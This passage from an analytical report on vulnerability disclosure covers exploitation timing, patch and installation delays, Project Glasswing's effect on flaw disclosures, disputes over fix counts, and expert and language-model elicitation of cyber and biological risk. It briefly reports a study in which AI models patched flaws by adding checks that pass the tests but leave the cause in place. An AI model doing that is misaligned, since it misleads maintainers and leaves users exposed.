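The time to exploit for a single flaw, PHP2Shell, depends heavily on which events are used to measure it. The first reported attempt came four days before the fix, giving a time to exploit of −4 days. Measured from the fix to confirmed break-ins, the time is at most a week. By 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) had reported attacks on targets in four countries and 24 compromised firewalls.

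Mayoral-Vilches's series is harder to reconcile with the others. He reports that the share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%, whereas *SoK* found no trend in CISA's listings and cites a study by the security firm VulnCheck that found none either. He counts exploits rather than attacks, which explains some of the difference. Follow-up time may explain more. Someone could have taken 771 days to write an exploit for a flaw from 2018, but not enough time has passed for that to happen with a flaw from 2025. The recent medians will therefore be too low unless every year gets the same follow-up period. Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that develops automated defences, which his paper recommends.

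For attackers who learn of a flaw from its publication, a few days is a reasonable starting value for w, their delay after publication, with a range that goes down to hours. A value of −7 days is unsuitable because negative values come from flaws that attackers had before the patch. The rediscovery rate already covers that risk, so using negative values for w would count it twice.

### Why records and laboratory tests disagree

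The range has to include hours because, in the laboratory, AI models have built exploits from new patches that quickly. Public records show no matching acceleration, for which there are at least three explanations.

Attackers may not be using AI agents much. *SoK* cites confirmed cases but finds no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to them. Many criminals still make money from stolen passwords and old flaws, so they have little reason to pay for new exploits. If this explanation is right, attackers' use of AI agents could rise quickly once somebody sells a convenient tool.

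Defenders may have kept up with the surge in disclosures. The number of disclosures more than doubled without the typical time to attack getting shorter, and protections that block an attack before the patch arrives could have stopped some attempts from becoming known incidents. But faster defence would not by itself stop attackers from trying sooner, so this explanation fits successful attacks better than attempts.

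The catalogues may also be missing attacks. CISA needs reliable evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw, and an attacker who quietly exploits a new one may leave none for months. This has happened before, since Bilge and Dumitraş found 11 previously unknown zero-days. If it is happening now, the figures for 2026 will get worse as investigators uncover earlier attacks.

A study could separate these explanations by choosing newly patched flaws at random, including ones that nobody is known to have attacked. Researchers would run real, unpatched copies of the software as decoys and record every attempt for 90 days. They would then search stored logs from a sample of companies for the same attacks. Few early attempts on the decoys would suggest that attackers have not adopted the tools. Many attempts on the decoys but few break-ins at the companies would point to successful defence. If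 researchers found many break-ins in the logs that never reached CISA's list, the explanation would be that the list is incomplete.

The decoys would have to be systems that an attacker can take over, unlike OffSeq's, and they would have to be isolated so that nobody can use them to attack others. The study would also have to cover flaws published after August 2026, when attackers could first download GLM 5.3.

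## How quickly defenders respond, and what early access changed

Fast attacks do less harm if defenders also respond quickly. Defenders lose time when the maker is slow to produce a fix and when users are slow to install it, and some flaws never get a fix. A finder should estimate these delays separately, because a longer embargo gives the maker more time to produce a fix but doesn't get users to install it sooner.

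### Whether publication hurries the maker

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publicity makes software makers patch sooner, which is the assumption behind disclosure deadlines. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws. They estimated that, at any given moment, a maker that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source makers were faster than the rest.

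If the chance of a patch is the same every day, multiplying it by 2.5 cuts the average remaining wait by 60%, for example from 100 days to 40. The expected-harm model above assumed that publication does not speed up the fix, so it overstated the harm from publishing immediately. With this effect included, the fix arrives after about five weeks instead of three months, and the expected harm from immediate publication falls from 65 to 50. Coordinated disclosure still has a lower expected harm, at 41, because attackers have to wait until there is a fix.

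The estimate is a rough guide at best. Finders do not publish at random, and when someone publishes early because attacks have begun, both the attacks and the publication give the maker reason to hurry. The records are also more than 15 years old, so they predate most of today's bug bounty programmes.

### From report to fix

The Zero Day Initiative gives makers 120 days before it publishes a flaw. *SoK* sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians are all just under the deadline, which suggests that many makers work to it, as Arora, Telang and Xu's model predicts. The median of 148 days mentioned earlier, for the latest quarter, is the highest in the series, but it is based on only six weeks of data. All these medians leave out flaws without a fix, so the typical wait is somewhat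 longer.

Chrome is much faster and has been improving. According to *SoK*, flaws reported by outsiders took a median of 50 days to fix between 2020 and 2023 and 44 days in 2025. In 2026, as noted earlier, the median was 36 to 45 days, or 16 to 26 if the report named an AI system as the finder. Those flaws may have been fixed faster because the AI supplied a crash that developers could reproduce at once, or because AI systems find flaws that are simpler to repair, but the medians don't show which.

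Software makers can move faster once attacks are under way. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites a study in which zero-days stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days after someone detected an attack. The mean was 34 days, so a minority took far longer.

AI does not yet speed up fixing flaws as reliably as it speeds up finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few patches succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The six flaws were deliberately hard, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary ones, and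 newer models have since come out.

Results from ordinary projects look better. The security firm Trail of Bits, which works on OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, lists 679 proposed fixes on its dashboard. Maintainers had accepted 466 (69%), and the other 213 were still pending. People also make incomplete fixes. A study that predates current AI models, cited in *SoK*, found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the flaw.

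### Reports that stay unfixed

Lbath and colleagues also collected data for nine reporting streams on the share of reports that led to a fix. Three of the streams, OSS-Fuzz, Project Zero and syzbot, are older than AI-based discovery.

| Programme | How reports reach the developers | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, a Google research team | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
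| OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service | Built into the projects' own work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, an automatic tester for Linux | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI company | In bulk, through a bug bounty platform | 1,060 | 12% |
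| Anthropic, without that review | In bulk, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

We can't conclude from the table that developers fix selected reports and ignore bulk ones, because the programmes differ in too many other ways, as Lbath and colleagues point out. The age of the reports alone can produce a large gap. Suppose developers everywhere fix half of all reports within 100 days and half of the remainder in each 100 days after that. A programme whose reports are all a year old would have 92% fixed, while one whose reports are all 15 days old would have 10%. Most of the shares in the table are totals up to a certain date, so a programme that has just sent thousands of reports looks worse than it is.

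The programmes also count different things as reports. Trail of Bits includes reports that maintainers closed on first inspection, some of which never needed a fix. A team that selects its reports has already excluded such cases. It may also choose serious flaws in products whose makers employ full-time security staff, while bulk reports often go to volunteers.

Even the two Anthropic rows are not a fair test of whether review helps, because the outside firms may have received the more serious findings or started earlier. A fair test would randomly assign confirmed flaws to be sent to developers either one at a time, with a proposed fix, or in bulk, and would follow all of them for the same length of time.

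The table shows that a finder cannot assume a report will lead to a fix. If only a quarter of a programme's reports have led to a fix when a 90-day deadline expires, automatic publication would expose users affected by the rest to attacks they cannot patch against.

### From fix to installation

Installation is the hardest delay to observe, because it happens on millions of machines that no maker or researcher controls. *SoK* cites a finding by Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches, that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. Attackers were already using these flaws, so organisations should have fixed them first. The measure is strict, since a company that has patched 990 of its 1,000 machines has presumably not fully remediated the flaw, but an attacker may need only one of the other ten.

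The way an update is delivered affects how quickly it gets installed. In the measurement where silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, updates that users had to install themselves took 41 days. Software can also reach users through an intermediary. Linux distributions, which package open-source programs for their users, typically ship a fix within a day of publication, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, but an administrator still has to install it.

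A maker that fixes flaws quickly can therefore still leave a long patch gap. The next table pairs two makers with two groups of users. One maker needs 20 days for a fix, like Chrome with AI-found flaws, and the other needs 110, like many makers in the Zero Day Initiative's records. One group of users gets silent updates, and the other works on company machines, where it takes six months for 90% of machines to install a fix. The calculation assumes that the same share of the remaining machines installs the fix each day.

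| Maker's time to fix | Users | Days from report to 90% installed | Part of that time after the fix is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | Silent updates | 110 | 90 |
| 20 days | Company machines | 200 | 180 |
| 110 days | Silent updates | 200 | 90 |
| 110 days | Company machines | 290 | 180 |

Suppose one maker releases a fix on day 20 and its users take 180 days to patch 90% of machines, while another releases a fix on day 110 and its users take 90 days. Both reach 90% on day 200, but the slower users are in more danger because attackers have 180 days to study the fix instead of 90. Among flaws that are attacked soon after disclosure, the median delay before an attack is two to five days, and about 94% of the company machines would still be open on day five. A maker that releases its fix in 20 days instead of 110 reduces the time in which somebody might rediscover the flaw, but does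 not shorten the patch gap.

### Who received Mythos Preview

In Landolt and colleagues' game, where a 24-week pre-release worked best, a single defender received the new model on the first day. The real pre-release, Project Glasswing, instead began on 7 April 2026 with twelve named launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

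Anthropic also gave access at the launch to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, puts the initial group at about 50 and reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in over 15 countries. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access.

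Early signs of extra repair work came from the partners. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But patch counts at a few companies cannot show what would have happened without the model.

### Comparing firms with and without access

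Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used the uneven access to estimate what the model changed. His study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026), follows 13 firms (the 12 launch partners and IBM) from six months before the launch to six months after. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which could never get the model because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. A second comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Mosk uses this group only through the end of May because some of its firms may have gained access in June.

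The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at firms without access from the change at firms with it. In simplified form, the main equation is

log(1 + disclosures) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + β × (1 if the firm has access, otherwise 0).

The logarithm makes this a comparison of proportional growth, which makes sense when some firms publish 100 flaws a month and others publish one. The estimate of β is 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra disclosures per firm per month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Flaws with an above-median impact rose about two and a half times, so the extra disclosures were not mainly trivial.

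The flaws also appear to have been new discoveries. The median time between reserving a flaw's catalogue number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas a backlog of old reports would have had old numbers. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32.

Mosk found no sign that this extra work slowed repairs. He used 658 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which are a good test because outsiders found these flaws and the firms had to fix them alongside the ones they found themselves. The firms with access became about 28% faster relative to other makers, with a 95% interval from 54% faster to 13% slower. Linux distributions also kept up with the extra flaws, although their security teams did not have the model.

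These repair times cover only flaws with a published fix. If a firm left its hardest reports unfixed, its average would look better because the data would omit them. A second measure, the share of reports fixed within 90 days, rose by 13 percentage points, but the standard error is so large that the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 55. The evidence rules out a serious slowdown in the average completed repair, but we can conclude much less from it about reports that remain unfixed.

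### A smaller share, the same number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws, however, did not change measurably. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

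The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall just because more flaws are published, which Mosk calls dilution. Suppose that firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If an AI model then finds another 1,200 flaws that no attacker uses, the same 14 are 0.6% of the total. The growth in disclosures that Mosk estimated is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the fall, even if attackers exploited just as many flaws as before.

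How people find flaws adds to the effect. Software makers learn of many zero-days because somebody detects an attack, but a flaw that an AI model finds by reading code usually has no known attack. Adding thousands of flaws from code scans will therefore reduce the share that are zero-days, even if attackers are as active as before.

The constant number is still useful evidence for someone deciding whether to publish. A widely used scoring system gave the additional flaws about the same chance of exploitation as earlier ones, and the amount of public attack code grew as fast as the number of disclosures, yet observed attacks did not rise with them. If attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws, publishing more flaws along with their fixes may add less harm than you would expect from their number.

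It does not show that defenders got ahead of attackers. If defenders had found flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall. The drop may take longer than six months to appear, since attackers probably prepared many of the 2026 attacks before the launch. The Glasswing firms together have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see at first.

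The counts are also imprecise. For flaws exploited within three months, the estimate is compatible with anything from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. Mosk's conclusion that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks is right for this window. But for flaws exploited within one month, the interval extends to about 2.6 times the earlier number, so a doubling remains possible.

### How far to trust the comparison

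Anthropic chose the launch partners because their software matters to many other people. These firms are bigger than those in either comparison group and might have been about to find more flaws anyway. To check this, Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect. His estimate also stayed at about 100% when he allowed the Glasswing firms their own upward trend, and it changed little when he left out any single firm. These checks make it unlikely that the whole increase was a coincidence, but its size depends on the comparison.

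| Comparison | Period | Increase in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| The 27 Chinese firms that Mosk identified by name | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a separate effect from February for Claude Opus 4.6 | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% (95% interval from −5% to 107%) |

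The last figure is lower than the headline result mostly because it covers a shorter period. In the first two months, the increase relative to Chinese firms averaged only about 45%. The 40% may also be too low, because some of the 26 firms may have been among the unnamed early recipients. Anthropic mentioned Oracle's faster repairs in May, which suggests that Oracle already had the model.

The longer comparison has the opposite problem. Chinese firms lacked every Anthropic model, not only Mythos Preview, and the 63% figure is an attempt to remove the effect of one model that was generally available elsewhere. They also publish under different rules, and most of the 267 firms rarely publish anything. About two thirds of the group's flaws came from five firms, and the two largest make routers. VulDB, an independent organisation that assigns many of the catalogue numbers for Chinese products,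 issued 18 in July, down from 172 in April. A dip like that makes the Glasswing firms' growth look larger for reasons unrelated to AI, but its effect was probably limited, because VulDB's monthly count recovered in August and the Chinese total was higher after the launch than before.

Access to Mythos Preview is unlikely to explain the full 120% increase, because outsiders also reported more flaws. External reports of flaws in the Glasswing firms' products roughly tripled, and nearly doubled relative to the Chinese firms, although independent researchers did not have the model. Some of these reports may have come from staff at other partners. Others probably came from people using public AI models, and newcomers found most of them.

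Experienced outsiders seem to have shifted their work from Glasswing firms' code to other firms' code. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. This shift could spread some of the benefit to firms without the model, though part of the decline in reports on Glasswing firms' code may continue a drift that began in 2025.

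The comparison of attacks is weaker than the comparison of disclosures. Researchers notice attacks on Chinese products a median of 175 days after publication, while the median for the Glasswing firms is the day of publication. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks in the Chinese group, which had only eight exploited flaws within three months. When the 26 non-Chinese firms are the comparison group, the one-month fall in attacks is no longer statistically significant, but the three-month fall is significant. Mosk calls the decline suggestive, which seems right.

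The study has no data on whether customers installed the fixes, so it cannot show whether they were any safer. It also doesn't measure how many flaws partners have found but not published. Partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, while access added only about 470 disclosures a month across all 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Some will turn out to be duplicates, and makers may fix others quietly, but a shortage of repair staff would show up first in this backlog.

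### The dispute over Anthropic's own reports

Outsiders can observe more of the backlog in open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports there. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger of 2 November 2026, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes. There were also 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

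These figures are compatible with Mosk's findings, because he studied large companies that mostly repair their own products, whereas the ledger tracks reports that Anthropic sent to open-source projects. Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's analysis against Anthropic's dashboard and points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits anything Microsoft or Cisco finds and patches in its own software. Well-staffed companies may be keeping up while volunteers fall behind.

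The number of fixes is low partly because many of the reports are recent. In September, VulnCheck had counted 2,096 reports without a confirmed fix. By November there were 4,866, so at least 2,770 of them, more than half, were less than two months old. Vendors typically take over three months to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, so it is too early to expect fixes for most of these.

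Timing does not explain the 15, however. If maintainers fixed half of all reports within 100 days, the 2,096 older reports should have produced over 600 fixes in those eight weeks. Either the maintainers are far slower than that, or the ledger lags behind their fixes. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Lbath and colleagues counted 629 fixes among 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard from the same date. VulnCheck's figures add up to nearly the same total, 5,083 reports, so the two counts must use different definitions or records of what is fixed.

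Whether the share of reports patched is rising or falling depends on the count used. Anthropic's first total, quoted on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), was 97 patches for 1,596 reports in May, or 6%. The dashboard shows that share doubling to 12% by November, while the ledger entries that VulnCheck used show a fall from 9% in September to 4%. Both shares are low, but only the ledger figures suggest that Anthropic's reports are getting less useful.

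Earlier in the year, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check its data. The ledger has since made some checks possible, but the disagreement over 217 and 629 shows why it needs to include definitions.

The maintainers' workload is less disputed. Anthropic said in its May update that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average covered the quickest 14%. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

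Checking the findings is another bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Projects that join the new service get free regular scans. VulnCheck objects that the service passes the checking on to maintainers, and reports that the project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. One project's rejections can't establish an overall error rate, but each took up a maintainer's time.

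Meanwhile, others can rediscover the candidate flaws that nobody has reported. In June, VulnCheck estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its pace then. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, others would find about 13% of the flaws at the back of the backlog before Anthropic reached them. At 13% a year, they would find about 28%. The true share could be higher, because anyone can now download a model that builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview and use it on the same open-source code.

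## What expert estimates add, and how far to trust them

Some of the quantities that matter most to a decision about publishing have no usable record. Man-made epidemics, for example, are too rare for past cases to show how often they happen. If the yearly chance of one were 0.3%, there would be a 74% chance of a century without any. If the yearly chance were 1.5%, there would still be a 22% chance, so a century without one would not be enough to tell the two rates apart reliably. An AI capability that appeared last month has no history, and attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet can't be counted until somebody catches them. In such cases, a finder who wants a number has to ask people to estimate it.

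### How structured elicitation works

Structured elicitation means getting numerical estimates from experts by a fixed procedure, which usually starts by breaking the question into parts. For example, few people can sensibly estimate next year's total damage from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, but a specialist may be able to estimate how many gangs there are, how often each attacks, what fraction of attacks succeed and how much a successful attack costs the victim. Multiplying these estimates gives the total, and anyone who disputes it can say which factor they would change.

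In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts first answer separately and write down their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, so that nobody defers to the most senior person, and the experts revise their answers. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A variant called IDEA asks each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to reduce overconfidence. The experts discuss their answers to clear up misunderstandings, but they don't have to agree, and the organisers average the final answers.

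A plain average gives every expert's estimate equal weight. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the truth nine times out of ten, and a middle value that the truth should exceed half the time. The method rewards narrow ranges and good calibration, meaning that predicted events happen about as often as the expert's stated probabilities imply. Here is an invented example with ten test questions.

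| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth below the range | 1 | 2 |
| Truth in the range, below the middle value | 4 | 2 |
| Truth in the range, above the middle value | 4 | 3 |
| Truth above the range | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Score for narrow ranges | 1 | 2 |
| Weight (product of the scores, as a share) | 97% | 3% |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one by chance. Expert B gives narrower ranges than Expert A, but half of them miss the true value. If A puts a risk at 10% and B puts it at 2%, the simple average is 6% and the weighted average is 9.7%.

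The weights are useful only if the test questions measure the kind of judgment the forecast needs. Someone who knows last year's ransomware figures may have no special insight into what criminals will do with next year's AI models. Weighting can also make little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz re-examined a study in which 22 specialists estimated how far melting ice sheets would raise the sea, the weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the unweighted one.

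### From AI test scores to risk figures

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to complete one step of an attack on a large American company, building and deploying working malware after getting in by email. Forecasters in another study had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts looked at five hacking exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest exercise its AI model could solve.

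Their answers suggested a chance of 30% to 35% with the AI models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. These ranges don't show that the experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. Only five people gave estimates for the fourth exercise. The three in one group said 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other both said 33%. The average is 48%, but nobody gave an estimate between 33% and 55%.

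The more worried group thought many criminals have weak technical skills and would gain a lot from an AI model that could solve hard problems. The other group replied that real malware work is much messier than a self-contained exercise, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Since members of each group had heard the same arguments, the five answers amount to little more than two opinions. Discussion did help one expert, who had probably misread the question about the easiest exercise and lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%.

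Murray and colleagues fitted a curve through the estimates, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed, and drew a wide band around it. They concluded that more exercises of this kind would not settle the dispute. A trial comparing attackers with and without AI would do more, because it would test the assumption the two groups disagreed about.

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered nine complete attack scenarios. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part, but they had time for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. A language model playing five different specialists supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

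The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI model became more capable. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others hardly did. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI figure in the briefing, apparently without noticing.

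To include the experts' uncertainty in the final estimate, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to get a distribution of total harm. Keeping each expert's answers together affects the result. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with a 5% success rate, and another expects 30 with a 20% rate. If each gang attacks once, the experts expect 0.5 and 6 successful attacks, or 3.25 on average. Averaging each factor first would give 20 gangs with a 12.5% success rate, or 2.5 successful attacks.

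In two of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from how they stated their ranges. For quantities, the study calculated the mean as

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6.

Suppose an expert's best guess without AI is 10 attacks a year, with a range from 5 to 100, which gives a mean of 24. With AI, the expert raises the best guess to 12 but gives a range from 8 to 20, so the mean is about 13. The expected number of attacks nearly halves, even though the expert thinks AI will make attacks more common.

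Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers get past all safeguards on AI models and that defenders do not react. A finder who used their totals would therefore start from a pessimistic case and would have to estimate the defenders' response separately.

### Panels of language models

Few people know both AI and the relevant threat well, and their time is expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, therefore discusses using simulated experts to supplement or replace human ones. Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea with panels of five characters, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the same language model. Repeating the human part of the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11.

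The researchers first checked the panels on questions with known answers, by hiding one AI system's score on a set of hacking tests and asking the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. The panel members' ranges were less reliable, and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Estimating a missing test score is also much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up a new tool. For the strongest AI model in the ransomware study, the human experts' median estimate was 30 gangs, compared with 27 for the GPT-5.1 panel and 175 for the Opus panel. Both AI panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, so their reasons don't explain why their estimates were so far apart.

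Panel members can also make the same mistake. The ransomware briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The organisers wanted an estimate of the payment by those who pay. The human experts all used the intended figure, but four of the five members of each AI panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims (30% of $550,000). In the discussion round, the only Opus character that had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the estimate was an outlier, which made the panel more unanimous but less accurate. The misreading disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question.

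A panel whose members share errors will look more certain than it should. Suppose each of five members is typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about 4.5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 9 points, but the members' answers differ by only about 4.5. Treating that spread as the uncertainty in the average would underestimate it by about half.

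In the ransomware study, characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, but by only 0.5 after discussion. The same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after discussion. A panel should therefore include several models, and its organisers should report the spread from the first round.

All five members of the panel behind *The Oracle's Gambit* ran on GPT-5.1, which weakens one of the results on pre-release. Different models would probably have disagreed more, which would have widened the ranges for the success rates. The 95% share of draws that favoured a pre-release of Mythos Preview therefore probably makes the choice look safer than it was.

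### Errors about pace and about consequences

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They answered first without any assumption, then under various assumptions about AI.

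| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Each such epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. But the numbers are rough: non-experts who can actually make a virus should be more worrying than an AI model with a high test score, yet the estimate for them is lower. Differences of a quarter of a percentage point are therefore probably meaningless.

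The estimated benefit of safeguards is large enough to take seriously, but it depends on using them all together. Companies would have to keep the leading AI models closed and resistant to misuse, and the major economies would have to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If anyone can download a comparable model, screening is the only one of these safeguards that still works.

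The experts expected the capability to arrive years later than it did. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's own summary, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

That was an error about pace, and it does not show whether 1.5% was a good estimate of the consequences. Imagine an expert who sees a 10% chance that AI will pass the test in time, and who puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it does not. The overall estimate is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17%, or about 0.3%. Once AI passes the test, the expert's own answers imply a risk of 1.5%, five times the first figure, without any change of mind about biology. (A real expert might change the 1.5% as well, since early success suggests that AI is progressing faster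 in general.)

Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 people, after o3 had passed the test (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The respondents' median probability for a man-made outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition was slightly broader. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. They were different people from those surveyed earlier, so nobody was necessarily inconsistent, but they evidently did not see the test result as a reason to expect a fivefold increase.

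The same people had also predicted the outcome of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which allowed a check on their view of consequences.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts in the first survey expected AI to pass a written test much later than it did, and those in the second expected it to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did. Superforecasters, who have a strong record on earlier questions, came closest, and virologists did worst. Cooke's method would give the virologists little weight if they did this badly on a series of questions, but one trial and 17 virologists are not enough to judge them. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate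 of the probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Someone deciding whether to publish a biological finding should therefore ask experts how large the risk would be if a stated capability existed, and then check separately whether it does. The risk estimate can remain useful for years, but an answer about whether the capability exists may be out of date by the time the survey appears. Evidence other than opinion also helps. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, combines expert estimates with historical cases and the frequency of comparable events.

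### Two estimates for ferret influenza

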